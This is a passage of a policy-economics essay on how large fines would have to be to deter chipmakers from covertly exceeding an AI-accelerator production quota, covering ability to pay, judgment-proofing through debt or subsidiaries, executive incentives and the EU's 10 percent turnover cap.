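A fine set at twice the gain from a covert run deters only if the chance of punishment is above one half, whether the run earns $15 million or $15 billion. Scaling the fine to the gain is an advantage over a fixed cap, but the multiple has to be larger when punishment is less likely.

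How much the firm pays also depends on the details of the rule. A court might order it to give up its gain on top of paying the fine, for a total of three times the gain. The U.S. Code's *Alternative Fine* for drug offences allows up to twice the gross profits "or other proceeds". If a chip law copied that wording and courts took proceeds to mean sales revenue, the fine would be larger, because the run in the example brings in $20 billion of sales. The table applies different rules to the same run.

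| Rule | Total payment, in billions of dollars | Deters if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the gain | 30 | 50 percent |
| Twice the sales revenue | 40 | 37.5 percent |
| Twice the gain, plus return of the gain | 45 | 33 percent |
| Four times the gain | 60 | 25 percent |
| Twenty times the gain | 300 | 5 percent |

Basing the fine on loss instead of gain would probably add little. The loss has to be financial, but the main harm from covert AI chips would be to the security the quota was meant to provide. Rival manufacturers could lose money if the extra chips pushed prices down. In the earlier example, where the price fell by $2,000 on five million legal accelerators, they would lose at most $10 billion, so a fine of twice their loss would still be smaller than a fine of twice the violator's gain.

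Whose gain counts matters more, since a foundry, a designer and a memory maker might share the extra profit from breaking the quota. U.S. Sentencing Commission guidelines once allowed fines of up to three times the gross gain "to all participants in the offense", but the Commission later deleted the multiple. A chip law with similar wording would stop a foundry from reducing its fine by passing most of the profit to a partner.

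Proving the gain can be difficult. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury must find, beyond reasonable doubt, nearly any fact that raises the maximum sentence, and in 2012 it extended this rule to criminal fines. Prosecutors can meet that standard, as they did with a Taiwanese maker of LCD screens that was fined $500 million, but a chipmaker's lawyers would contest their assumptions about costs and prices.

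A legislature could avoid much of this argument by setting a fixed fine for each wafer over the quota. Inspectors would then have to prove only the number of wafers. With $750,000 of rent per wafer and p at 25 percent, the break-even fine is $3 million per wafer, and a somewhat higher fine would deter. The fine would have to follow the market price of accelerators, or it would become too low as they grew scarcer.

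### What the largest chipmakers could pay

Fines set at high multiples work only if the violator can pay them. Polinsky and Shavell argue that governments generally have a lot of room to raise fines. They cite research finding that monetary sanctions on companies in American federal courts in the 1980s averaged only 33 percent of the harm, not counting restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits.

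The leading chipmakers are among the most profitable companies in history, and TSMC's recent cash flow would cover a $60 billion fine in about a year and a half. A quota could make them richer still. Suppose that a company legally makes L accelerators a year, secretly makes X more, and earns the same rent r on every one. The needed fine is X × r / p, and the yearly rent on its legal output is L × r. Dividing one by the other gives the number of years of legal rent that the fine would consume:

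X / (L × p).

The rent cancels out here as well, because scarcity raises both the profit from cheating and the money the company has to pay a fine. With five million legal accelerators, half a million hidden ones and p at 25 percent, the fine would equal about five months of legal rent. With p at 5 percent, it would equal two years of legal rent.

This argument is probably the best answer to the worry that scarcity makes the necessary fine too large to pay, but it applies only to a company that collects the rent on a large legal output. To pay the fine, a rival with a tenth of the market would need four years of rent at 25 percent and twenty years at 5 percent. A foundry that sold its legal wafers at ordinary prices and took a large share of the rent only on the hidden ones would also be less able to pay.

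A company doesn't have to pay the whole fine at once. Becker recommended instalments so that more offenders could pay fines and avoid other punishments. A chipmaker could also borrow or sell new shares. Instalments must carry interest, or they reduce the real value of the fine. If a company discounts future money at 8 percent a year, a $60 billion fine paid in fifteen equal yearly instalments without interest costs it only about $34 billion in today's money. At p = 0.25, the expected cost is $8.6 billion, which would not deter a $15 billion run.

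A chipmaker would also find it hard to put its assets out of reach, because it can transfer cash abroad but not its fabs. Seizing the fabs would be a poor way to collect $60 billion, since the buildings and machines would fetch far less in a forced sale than they are worth to a working chipmaker. But the owner would lose the profits from them if it refused to pay, and that gives the authorities leverage. TSMC also has factories and customers in the United States and Japan, so more than one government has some power over it.

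BP survived very large costs from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon drilling rig disaster, which spilled oil into the Gulf of Mexico. By early 2018 BP put the total at about $65 billion, almost four times its 2009 profit. It suspended its dividend for three quarters, sold tens of billions of dollars of assets and made a loss in 2010, but it was profitable again in 2011. A $20.8 billion settlement with the US government and five states, which a court approved in 2016, spread most of the payments over more than fifteen years.

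Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed software in about 11 million diesel cars to cheat emissions tests. By 2020 the scandal had cost the company more than €30 billion, nearly three times its 2014 profit. Volkswagen made a loss in 2015, returned to profit in 2016 and sold more vehicles that year than any other carmaker.

If TSMC had to pay as much as BP did relative to profit, it would owe about $370 billion at its current rate of earnings. That is more than the $300 billion needed if the chance of detection is 5 percent. The comparison favors the case for fines, because TSMC's profits come from a boom and BP had many years to pay.

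Most of the money in both cases went on cleaning up, compensating victims, and buying back or repairing cars, rather than on fines. The largest single penalties were a $5.5 billion civil penalty for BP and a $2.8 billion criminal fine for Volkswagen. The totals are good evidence that large companies can pay, but weak evidence that governments would impose a $60 billion penalty for breaking a quota, when there might be no oil-covered beaches to clean or cheated car owners to compensate. The prospect of such costs also didn't stop Volkswagen from cheating, perhaps because its managers thought nobody would find out.

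### Raising the chance of detection

Becker's advice to save money on detection is less compelling for a chip quota than for ordinary crime, because police have to watch millions of people, while inspectors would have to watch only a small number of fabs in known locations. A hundred inspectors at $300,000 a year each (an invented figure) would cost $30 million a year per fab, which is tiny compared with the gain from one covert run.

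Better detection reduces the needed fine most where detection is poor. For the $15 billion run, raising p from 5 to 25 percent cuts the needed fine by $240 billion, and raising it from 25 to 50 percent cuts it by another $30 billion. Combining several imperfect checks can also make detection much more likely. Suppose that cameras, inventory audits and employee interviews each have an independent 30 percent chance of exposing the run. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If the authorities can then prove nine cases out of ten, p is about 59 percent and the needed fine is about $25 billion, so even a rule of twice the gain is enough. But the checks may not be independent. A manager who can falsify the scrap records may also be able to keep interviewers away from the employees who know about the run.

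Informers could reduce the needed fine much further. In *Optimal Fines in the Era of Whistleblowers* (2007), Buccirossi and Spagnolo simulated how fines affect cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree on prices. They argue that earlier simulations greatly overstated the fine needed because they ignored each member's fear that another will report first. With rewards for whistleblowers, they found that the smallest fine with a deterrent effect falls below 10 percent of Becker's level. For the $15 billion run at p = 0.25, that would be less than $6 billion, well within a 10 percent turnover cap for TSMC.

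A laboratory experiment supports rewarding informers. In *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues had people play companies that could form cartels. Letting members who reported escape the fine deterred some cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. When informers received rewards, participants reported cartels systematically and prices fell. Unlike a cartel, a covert production run might involve only one company, with no rival who could report it. But that company would still need engineers, packagers and a buyer, any of whom could claim a reward.

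A manufacturer might report its own covert run if the law reduced the fine for confessing. Polinsky and Shavell show that this discount need not weaken deterrence. If an offender faces a $1,000 fine with a 10 percent chance of detection, a certain fine of $99 for confessing is slightly more attractive and deters almost as well. A chipmaker facing a $60 billion fine with a 25 percent chance of detection could likewise confess and pay just under $15 billion. A new chief executive who discovered a predecessor's covert run might well accept. The discount works only if the threat of the full fine is believable, so the government must still be able to impose the $60 billion.

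### Workers, customers and shareholders

Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that a fine on a company often falls on shareholders and customers who are unlikely to be responsible for the violation, which makes it a poor way to punish the guilty. Supporters of fines answer that the purpose is to deter, and that if a fine is large enough to do so, nobody should have to pay it. That is persuasive only if executives correctly judge the odds of being caught. Some will misjudge them and cheat, so it still matters who bears the fine.

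Shareholders would have received much of the profit from a covert run. The first $15 billion of a $60 billion fine takes that profit back, and the other $45 billion is a real loss. This loss can be defended on the grounds that shareholders choose the directors, who supervise the managers. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, a company that faces the right fine has good reason to design its contracts and monitoring so that employees obey the law. But investors who sell their shares before the authorities discover the run can keep their profit, and the people who bought from them bear the fine.

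A fine for past conduct doesn't raise the cost of making the next chip, so it gives the company no new reason to charge customers more. Under a binding quota, the price depends on what buyers will pay for the permitted number of chips, and a profit-seeking manufacturer already charges that price. The fine also gives a company that profits from each legal chip no reason to dismiss the people who make them. Becker counted the money raised by fines as an advantage over prison because it can compensate victims. A government could use some of it to support workers and suppliers if the company did cut back.

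These replies hold as long as the company can pay from profits, reserves and new capital. If a fine forces it to cancel new factories or close production lines, customers lose supply and workers lose jobs. A $60 billion fine would probably not force TSMC to do either, especially if it paid in instalments, but a $300 billion fine could. This is another reason for supporters of fines to spend money on inspection first.

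## The case that the firm cannot pay the fine it would take

If inspectors had a 5 percent chance of catching the $15 billion covert run, the fine needed to deter it would be $300 billion, more than everything TSMC owns. Some economists and lawyers think companies often can't pay the fine that would deter them, partly because a company can arrange its finances so that it has little to lose.

The theory comes from accident law. Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that might cause more harm than they can pay for. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric company with $100 million in assets is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the company can't lose more than its $100 million, so it decides as if that were the most an accident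 could cost.

### Shavell's model

In Shavell's model, an injurer can make an accident less likely by taking care. Let x be the cost of care, a(x) the chance of an accident, H the harm if one happens and y the injurer's assets. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

x + a(x) × H.

Under strict liability, an injurer has to pay for every accident it causes, however careful it was. If it is risk neutral and its assets are smaller than the harm, it minimizes

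x + a(x) × y.

Because y is smaller than H, each dollar spent on care saves the injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer spends too little on it. The table shows this, in millions of dollars, for a hypothetical plant where an accident would do $100 million of harm.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Average cost to society | Average cost to an owner with $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
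| 0 | 10% | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 7% | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 5% | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.5% | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 3% | 7.0 | 5.2 |

Society does best if the owner spends $3 million, but an owner with $40 million in assets spends only $1 million. An owner with less than about $33 million spends nothing, and only one with more than about $67 million spends the full $3 million. (Shavell treats care as effort rather than cash, so that taking care doesn't use up the assets.)

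Under a negligence rule, the owner pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the law requires $3 million of care. The owner with $40 million can then escape liability by spending $3 million, while its cheapest careless option still costs $3.8 million on average, so it takes proper care. Carelessness becomes the better choice only for an owner with less than $30 million. Summers had already analyzed this advantage of negligence, in a model with risk-neutral injurers and no liability insurance.

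Shavell also asks whether the injurer should engage in the risky activity at all. Suppose the plant earns $5 million a year before the costs of care and accidents. Nobody should run it, since those costs are at least $6.5 million. Under strict liability, the owner with $40 million still runs it because the owner bears only $3.8 million of those costs. Under negligence, the owner also runs it, spending $3 million on care and paying nothing for the accidents that still happen. A rich owner would do the same under negligence, so the negligence rule improves care but doesn't stop activities that aren't worth their risks.

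If insurance is optional, it is unlikely to cover the part of a liability that the injurer cannot pay. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral injurer in this position buys no insurance.

### From accidents to a deliberate breach

Deciding to make a covert run is like deciding to run the dangerous plant. Let A be the firm's ability-to-pay ceiling. If the fine is larger than A, the firm pays only A, so the fine deters it only when

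p × A > G.

For a chipmaker, taking care includes counting wafers accurately, auditing the counts, and supervising fab managers who might exceed the quota without permission. A firm with few assets would spend too little on these. A government could fine only firms that neglected a prescribed counting procedure, which would give poorer firms a stronger reason to follow it. But a firm that cheats on purpose could follow the procedure and enter false numbers, so this rule works better against honest miscounts than against secret production.

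Shavell's result about negligence gives some support to the use of fines. A firm that obeys the quota pays no fine, just as a careful owner under negligence pays no damages. The firm's assets therefore have to exceed G / p, but they don't have to match the harm. Suppose the chips from the $15 billion run did $1 trillion of damage to national security. At p = 0.25, a fine could still deter a company with $70 billion in assets from the run, even though the company could never pay for the damage.

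The comparison with accidents fails in several ways. An accident earns the injurer nothing beyond the care it saved, whereas a covert run brings in cash that can go towards the fine. If the firm still holds a fraction g of the gain when the authorities catch it, they can take A + gG, and the fine can deter any gain below

p × A / (1 − p × g).

With $35 billion of other assets and p = 0.25, this limit is $8.75 billion if the gain has disappeared and about $11.7 billion if all of it remains. The higher limit makes the problem somewhat milder than in Shavell's model.

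The violator also chooses how large the violation is, while Shavell's accident does a fixed amount of harm. Even a very rich company could choose a run so large that it couldn't pay the fine needed to deter it. If the authorities could take TSMC's $110 billion of cash and securities, and p stayed at 25 percent, the fine would fail to deter any run larger than about 36,700 wafers, which is about 1 percent of TSMC's estimated yearly output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers. The true threshold is probably higher, since a larger run would be easier to detect.

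Some of Shavell's examples are small businesses, such as a nightclub whose owner couldn't pay for the harm from a fatal fire, though he adds that oil spills and harmful drugs could exhaust the assets of large companies too. The harm from an accident can be far out of proportion to the size of the business. But the gain from a covert run depends on how many chips the company can make, so large chipmakers with a lot to gain usually have large assets as well.

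Unlike a company that might have an accident, a company that plans to cheat knows when the violation will begin and can move its money first.

### The deterrence trap

In *No Soul to Damn*, Coffee (1981) coined the term "deterrence trap" for cases where the fine needed to deter a corporation is more than it can pay. Suppose a chipmaker could raise at most $20 billion, and the chance of being caught and fined is p = 0.25. Deterring a covert run that earns $2 billion takes a fine of $8 billion, which the company can pay, but deterring one that earns $6 billion takes $24 billion. Setting the statutory fine at $24 billion or $100 billion makes no difference, because the company can't pay more than $20 billion. Its expected loss is therefore at most $5 billion, which leaves an expected gain of at least $1 billion from the larger run.

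The authorities could still deter this run by raising p above 30 percent, which is the gain divided by what the company can pay. If p fell to 5 percent, the company would expect to lose at most $1 billion, and even the $2 billion run would be worthwhile.

Becker advised spending less on inspection and raising the fine, but this works only until the fine reaches the most the company can pay.

Coffee was also concerned about who bears a large fine. Shareholders bear the expected cost through a lower share price, and if the company can't absorb the rest, its creditors and employees suffer. Shareholders can lose at most their whole investment. Coffee (2022) describes this limit as a ceiling on any attempt to discipline companies through their shareholders.

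This limit can make the largest effective fine smaller than the company's total assets. Suppose the chipmaker's business is worth $20 billion and it owes lenders $12 billion, so its shares are worth $8 billion. A $14 billion fine would cost the shareholders all $8 billion. The other $6 billion would come from the lenders, or go unpaid if they have a prior claim. If the directors care only about shareholders, they treat every fine above $8 billion as a fine of $8 billion. At p = 0.25, this deters only violations that gain the company less than $2 billion, or slightly more if it still holds some of the proceeds.

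Atkinson (2019), in *Corporate Sanctions and Capital Structure*, argues that shareholders of an indebted company prefer to pay penalties by selling assets rather than issuing securities, which shifts part of the cost to creditors and harms workers. Beyond a certain point, a higher fine would hurt more creditors and workers without giving shareholders any further reason to obey.

### How a company can make itself judgment-proof

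*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2005) begins with New York taxis in the 1990s. A taxi company's most valuable asset was its medallion, a transferable licence worth about $275,000. Owners borrowed against their medallions, which gave lenders a claim on them ahead of accident victims. Owners of large fleets also divided their taxis among many small companies with two or three medallions each. A jury awarded one permanently disabled victim $3.2 million, but he couldn't collect it and settled for $132,000.

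Che and Spier give a numerical example. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value, and the business will bring in $200 of cash. There is a one-in-ten chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. If the lender has first claim (senior debt), the victim can take only the $200 of cash, and the entrepreneur's expected profit is $180. If the victim has first claim, the victim can take all $500, so the lender charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the entrepreneur's expected profit falls to $150. Senior debt therefore moves $30, on average, from victims to the entrepreneur.

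Senior debt can also make the business safer, because its lower interest rate leaves the entrepreneur with more to lose. Suppose precautions that cost the entrepreneur $18 lower the chance of an accident from 20 to 10 percent. With senior debt, the entrepreneur has $200 at stake, so the precautions save $20 on average and are worth taking. With junior debt, the stake is only $167, so they save $16.70 and the entrepreneur doesn't take them.

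This benefit disappears if the entrepreneur can borrow as much as they like. An entrepreneur who borrows another $200 against the future cash and spends it leaves nothing for a victim to take and has no financial reason to be careful. In the full model, the owner weighs what they can keep from an extra borrowed dollar against the chance of having to repay it. The owner repays it if the business stays solvent, but if the business fails, the repayment comes out of money that the victims would have received. Suppose the owner can keep 90 cents of the extra dollar and the business has an 80 percent chance of staying solvent. The owner then gains an average of 10 cents by borrowing it. Even a business that could have paid for every accident may therefore borrow so much that it no longer can.

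A chipmaker could do something similar before a covert run. Suppose it has $50 billion after debts, the law lets a court take all of it, and p is 0.25. A run that earns $10 billion isn't worthwhile, since the expected fine is $12.5 billion. Now suppose the company first borrows $30 billion against its fabs and pays the money to shareholders. If this costs 5 cents per dollar in fees, taxes and interest, the company spends $1.5 billion and reduces the expected fine to $5 billion. The run now has an expected profit of $3.5 billion.

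Moving a dollar out of reach is worthwhile if it costs less than p dollars, or 25 cents here. Better inspection raises p, so it also gives a company that still intends to cheat more reason to hide its money.

The company could also put the risk in a subsidiary. Che and Spier say their model covers a parent that owns the valuable assets and rents them to a subsidiary that runs the risky business. A chipmaker's parent could keep the cash, patents and machines while a thinly funded subsidiary leased the fab and held the production licence. The subsidiary would have almost nothing to lose, like the reseller in the earlier example, unless a court could hold the parent liable.

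The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki took this idea much further. LoPucki imagined that the oil company Exxon sold all its assets, kept using them under contract and paid the cash to its shareholders. Its operations would be unchanged, but it would own nothing that a creditor could seize. Schwarcz's *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing* describes and disputes LoPucki's work.

A company can escape a fine equal to the harm it causes if officials are afraid to bankrupt it. Atkinson (2024), in *Mandatory Equity Issuances as a First-Best Solution to Punishing Corporate Misconduct*, models a company that chooses its debt and its misconduct before a prosecutor chooses the fine. The prosecutor dislikes both letting the company off lightly and the job losses that would follow a bankruptcy. If the prosecutor could commit in advance to a fine equal to the harm, the company would neither borrow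 nor break the law. Without that commitment, the company does both and receives a fine smaller than the harm.

Suppose the company in this model has gained $4 billion from misconduct and has two businesses, each with an 80 percent chance of being worth $10 billion and a 20 percent chance of being worth nothing. If it has no debt, a $12 billion fine bankrupts it only when both businesses fail, a 4 percent chance. If it has already borrowed $4 billion and paid that to shareholders, the same fine bankrupts it when either business fails, a 36 percent chance. A prosecutor who worries about jobs might cut the fine to $10 billion to bring the risk back to 4 percent. The debt would then have reduced the company's fine by $2 billion, even though the company could probably have paid the full amount.

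Atkinson (2026) develops this theme with a model in *Leverage as Leverage in Corporate Misconduct*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Law and Economics*. The model's assumption about how prosecutors behave is realistic. In *Corporate Liability, Collateral Consequences, and Capital Structure*, Atkinson (2023) found that the vast majority of government bodies that penalize organisations have policies for reducing penalties that would hurt employees, customers or the public. The model doesn't show whether companies actually borrow to exploit these policies.

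### Why restructuring may not work

Schwarcz argues that schemes like the hypothetical Exxon one are mostly irrational. When a company sells an asset to an unrelated buyer, it receives cash of about the same value, which creditors can take instead. The company becomes judgment-proof only when it pays the cash out, and doing so on a large scale brings taxes, bad publicity and the risk of personal or criminal liability. An unrelated bank or buyer would also want payment for taking part. Schwarcz cites James White, who found no sign in the data that such techniques were spreading.

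Transfers between a parent and its subsidiary are easier to arrange, because nobody on the other side bargains for a fair price. Schwarcz accepts that theory alone can't predict how common they will be, but thinks existing bankruptcy, corporate, tort and criminal law controls them well enough. Courts can sometimes make shareholders, including a parent company, pay a company's debts ("piercing the corporate veil"). They can also reverse payments that a company made to cheat its creditors.

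These rules would be quite effective against a chip scheme run through a subsidiary with almost no assets. The parent would probably have ordered the run, supplied the designs and sold the wafers, so prosecutors could charge the parent for its own conduct. Such a subsidiary would also struggle to operate as a foundry, because it would need money for new machines and would have to convince customers that it will still exist in five years.

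Ordinary payouts to shareholders are harder to reverse. Nvidia returned $28 billion to shareholders in a single quarter, and ordinary business reasons are enough to explain it. American bankruptcy law generally lets courts reverse fraudulent transfers made in the two years before a bankruptcy, and many state laws allow about four years. If inspectors discovered a secret production run six years later, most of the profit could have been paid out too long ago for courts to recover it under these laws.

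Che and Spier propose a rule that would make excessive borrowing pointless. Lenders would have first claim on a company's assets up to a set limit, roughly what its business needs, and victims would be paid before lenders recovered anything beyond that limit. A chip law could put the authority that collects fines in the victims' place. This would discourage companies from borrowing to escape a fine but wouldn't help if they paid out cash they already had.

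### When a manager makes the decision

The calculations so far treat the company as a single decision-maker, but managers decide whether to break the quota, and directors set the managers' pay. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer show in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (2025, revised May 2026) how a company can weaken a fine's deterrent effect by changing a manager's pay.

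In their model, a manager divides the company's resources between a legitimate activity and a harmful one. Let b and h be the shares of resources that go to each, so that b + h is at most 1. In their main example, the company's profit is

4√b + 3√h − fine.

Because of the square roots, each additional unit of resources put into an activity adds less profit than the one before. Running either activity takes effort, so the manager needs a share of the profit to do the work. Without a fine, the company earns most when 64 percent of its resources go to the legitimate activity and 36 percent to misconduct. A profit share of 0.4 percent is enough to make the manager choose this split.

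The government then introduces a fine of 0.4√h, which lowers the return on misconduct from 3 to 2.6. Under the old contract, the manager cuts misconduct from 36 to 26 percent of resources and leaves the freed resources idle, because using them would no longer earn the manager enough to justify the effort. The directors respond by raising the manager's profit share to 0.42 percent. The manager then puts the idle resources back to work, but some go into misconduct, which rises to 30 percent. The fine cuts the harm to society from 9 to 7.65 under the old contract, but the new contract raises it to 8.17.

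The new contract reverses only part of the fine's effect. Once the fine reaches 3√h, misconduct earns the company nothing, and the most profitable contract leads to no misconduct. For a covert run, the equivalent is an expected fine of at least G. The paper is therefore not evidence that companies can use pay contracts to defeat a fine that large. Its result matters when a ceiling keeps the fine below that level, because a small increase may then achieve less than it seems to.

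If a fine is fixed, tightening a limit can increase misconduct. Suppose the fine is 0.25 and applies only when misconduct exceeds the limit. If the limit is 20 percent of resources, the company stays at the limit, because the extra profit from returning to 36 percent would be less than the fine. If the government tightens the limit to 5 percent, complying would lose the company more than the fine, so it returns to 36 percent and pays. Similarly, if a ceiling kept the fine for breaking a chip quota low, reducing the quota's small allowance for counting errors might lead a chipmaker to go from a small excess to a full covert run.

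Fining the manager personally is more powerful, but only if the manager pays the fine. In one example from the paper, a fine of 0.04 is twice the manager's pay. To restore the old incentives, the company has to raise the manager's profit share from 0.4 percent to about 9.3 percent, which costs shareholders 0.44. Promising to reimburse the fine costs them only 0.04. Admati and colleagues note that such promises and liability insurance are common in executive contracts. Delaware's rules exclude deliberate crimes, but the exclusion applies only after a final court judgment, and most cases settle before then.

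These results assume that misconduct is profitable after penalties, that the directors set pay to maximize profit, and that a single manager controls what the company does. The model treats moral objections only as something higher pay can overcome. The single-manager assumption is the least realistic, because a covert run would involve many engineers and interviews by inspectors. The directors might not need to know about the run, though, since paying a manager for profit also rewards profit from sources the directors don't notice.

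Managers can also break the quota when shareholders would prefer them not to. Suppose an executive's bonus is a fixed share of profit, and there is a chance m that the executive will still be at the company and lose an equal share of the fine when it arrives. The fine deters the executive only if

p × m × F > G.

If p is 0.25 and the executive has an even chance of leaving before the fine is imposed, the fine needed to deter the $15 billion run doubles from $60 billion to $120 billion. Shareholders who understood this would want contracts that let them recover past bonuses. Coffee argued that the law should punish the individual decision-maker as well as the firm.

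Admati and colleagues also object to discounts for companies that confess. The discount that Polinsky and Shavell recommend is safe because a company that confesses still pays almost as much as the expected fine. If the law instead let a chipmaker pay $6 billion after confessing to the $15 billion run, the company could confess immediately after the run and keep $9 billion. In one of the paper's examples, a 50 percent discount leads a company to cheat for two periods, planning to confess in the third, and total harm rises from 7.9 to 9.2. When the original fine is lower, the same discount reduces harm slightly because the company stops sooner than it would without the discount.

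### Rich and poor chipmakers

This argument fits TSMC poorly, because the company could pay the $60 billion fine for the example run out of a year's profit. To leave itself without the money to pay, it would have to give up well over $100 billion that it could use to build fabs, and a court could still demand instalments from its later profits. The necessary fine would be more than TSMC could pay only if the chance of detection were very low or the run were much larger.

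The argument applies much better to a loss-making chipmaker. Suppose its shares are worth $5 billion, its lenders have first claim on its fabs, and a covert run would earn $3 billion. Even a fine that wiped out the shareholders would deter the run only if the chance of being fined were above 60 percent. If the company is also likely to fail without new money, its shareholders risk little by cheating, because the fine would take a business they would probably lose anyway. By contrast, directors of a healthy company have many years of future profits to protect.

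Among the companies compared earlier, SMIC is the clearest example of a firm that could not pay a large enough fine, while Intel's position is uncertain. Financially weaker companies may also be able to make fewer advanced chips, which limits both what they could gain by breaking the quota and what they could pay. Inspectors who know which companies are in financial trouble can also watch them more closely.

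A chipmaker's finances can change quickly. Atkinson discusses the case of Hynix, a South Korean memory maker whose fine US authorities reduced in the 2000s because they feared for its solvency. The company, now SK Hynix, can sell all the high-bandwidth memory it makes. Atkinson also found that officials often misjudge the financial health of the listed companies whose penalties they reduce. If a chipmaker is having a bad year, a court could let it pay in instalments instead of permanently lowering the fine.

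## The case that the law caps the fine first

TSMC could raise $60 billion for a fine, but under a cap like the one in EU competition law it would owe at most about $18.7 billion. On this view the chipmaker's wealth hardly matters, because courts and regulators cannot fine it more than the statute allows. Such caps are common, and many depend on a company's sales rather than on what it gained by breaking the rule.

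### The 10 percent rule

The best-known ceiling is in Regulation 1/2003, which lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, fine companies for cartels and for abusing a dominant position. Article 23(2) limits the fine on each "undertaking" to 10 percent of its total turnover in the preceding business year (EUR-Lex consolidated text, 2009). According to the European Commission's *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021), a 1962 regulation had identical provisions on fines, so the ceiling is more than sixty years old.

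An undertaking is a whole economic unit. According to the European Commission, it consists of the highest liable parent company and all of its subsidiaries, and the cap is based on their consolidated worldwide turnover. A chipmaker therefore couldn't lower the cap by putting its fab in a small subsidiary that it controls. The preceding year is the one before the decision, so the cap rises if the company's turnover grows during the investigation.

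But changes of ownership can lower the cap. The fastener maker YKK bought Stocko, which had already joined a cartel, and the Commission fined Stocko €19.25 million, much more than 10 percent of its own turnover. On YKK's appeal, the EU's highest court held that the cap for the years before the purchase depended on Stocko's turnover alone, according to the National Law Review. *Setting Fines in Antitrust Cases* (Gentile, Reims and Petrov, 2021) describes a similar ruling that limited part of the chemical company Sasol's fine to 10 percent of a joint venture's turnover. Chipmakers also build some fabs as joint ventures, and covert production at one of these might face a much lower cap than the same production at a fab with a single owner.

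Chambers' *Cartels 2025* (2025) explains that the cap applies separately to each infringement. Two unconnected covert production runs could therefore cost TSMC up to $37.4 billion. But EU courts usually treat a series of acts that serve one plan as a single continuous infringement, so a chipmaker that overproduced every month for three years would probably face only one cap.

Regulation 1/2003 also allows some smaller penalties. The Commission can fine a company up to 1 percent of turnover, or about $1.9 billion for TSMC, for giving inspectors misleading answers or incomplete records. It can also charge up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, about $26 million a day for TSMC, until a company ends an infringement or lets inspectors in. These daily payments start only from a date that the Commission sets in a decision, so they can't punish a production run that is already over. If no investigation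 begins within five years of the end of an infringement, the Commission can no longer fine the company.

### A covert run under the EU's fining guidelines

The Commission applies the cap near the end of a longer calculation, set out in its 2006 guidelines. The steps in a cartel case are as follows.

1. The Commission takes one year's sales of the products concerned, usually from the last full year of the infringement.
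2. It multiplies them by a percentage for gravity, at most 30. For cartels the percentage starts at 15.
3. It multiplies the result by the number of years the infringement lasted.
4. It adds an "entry fee" of 15 to 25 percent of one year's sales, however short the infringement was.
5. It raises the amount for things like repeat offences or obstruction, and lowers it for things like a minor role.
6. It can raise the amount again for a company with large sales elsewhere, or to make the fine exceed the gain.
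7. It cuts anything above 10 percent of worldwide turnover.
8. It subtracts discounts for confessing or settling and, very rarely, for inability to pay.

Gentile and colleagues reviewed how the Commission applied these steps up to mid-2020. Most cartels received a gravity percentage of 15 to 17, and the highest was 25, for a cartel in marine hoses. The entry fee nearly always used the same percentage. Sony paid 30 percent extra for obstruction in a videotape case, after it refused to answer questions and an employee shredded documents during an inspection. The increase for large companies was usually 10 or 20 percent. Gentile and colleagues found no case in which the Commission had raised a cartel fine specifically to exceed the gain, although that would be the most important step under the economic theory of deterrence.

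The Commission has no power over chip quotas, but a quota authority could copy its method. Suppose a violator of TSMC's size spreads the 20,000-wafer run over a year, hides it by falsifying records, and sells the 500,000 accelerators itself for $20 billion. The calculated fine depends heavily on whether the authority counts only sales of the covert chips or sales of every wafer made with the 3- and 5-nanometre processes. Sales of those wafers would come to about $112 billion a year if they still bring in 60 percent of TSMC's revenue. The table uses 16 percent for both gravity and the entry fee, and gives amounts in billions of dollars.

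| Step | Only covert chips count | All advanced wafers count |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant sales | 20 | 112 |
| 16 percent for one year | 3.2 | 17.9 |
| Entry fee of 16 percent | 3.2 | 17.9 |
| 30 percent extra for obstruction | 8.3 | 46.6 |
| 20 percent extra for large sales elsewhere | 10.0 | not applied |
| Fine after the cap | 10.0 | 18.7 |

If only the covert chips count, the fine is $10 billion, so the violator keeps $5 billion even if punishment is certain. The cap does not cause this shortfall. The authority would have to use its power to set a fine above the gain, and the cap would then leave it only $3.7 billion of room.

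If all advanced wafers count, the cap cuts the fine by $28 billion. Abolishing the cap would help, but the uncapped fine of $46.6 billion would deter the run only if the chance of detection, p, were above 32 percent, because the method for setting the fine doesn't divide the gain by p.

The method works even less well against a foundry that sells its covert wafers at an ordinary price. At $20,000 each, the wafers bring in $400 million. The steps in the first column give a fine of about $200 million, which is less than the foundry's $270 million profit on the run.

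A simple condition shows when a company reaches the cap. Let s be the share of its turnover that comes from the relevant products, g the gravity percentage, T the number of years and e the entry fee. Before any adjustments, the fine exceeds the cap when

s × (g × T + e) > 10 percent.

If g and e are both 16 percent and the infringement lasts one year, the cap applies when the relevant products bring in more than 31 percent of the company's turnover. For a five-year infringement, the threshold falls to about 10 percent. The cap is therefore more likely to apply to specialised companies and long infringements.

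### How often fines reach the cap

Most cartel fines in Europe are far below 10 percent of turnover. The European Commission's *Cartel Statistics* (2021) covers 361 fines imposed under the 2006 guidelines through 2019, excluding companies that received immunity. Of these, 199 were below 1 percent of the company's worldwide turnover and only 25 were between 9 and 10 percent.

These numbers somewhat understate the cap's effect, because the Commission subtracts discounts for confessing after it applies the cap. If the Commission cuts a company's fine to 10 percent of turnover and then halves it for cooperation, the statistics show a fine of 5 percent. Gentile and colleagues counted 40 companies whose fines the cap had reduced, or roughly one fine in nine, all in cartel cases.

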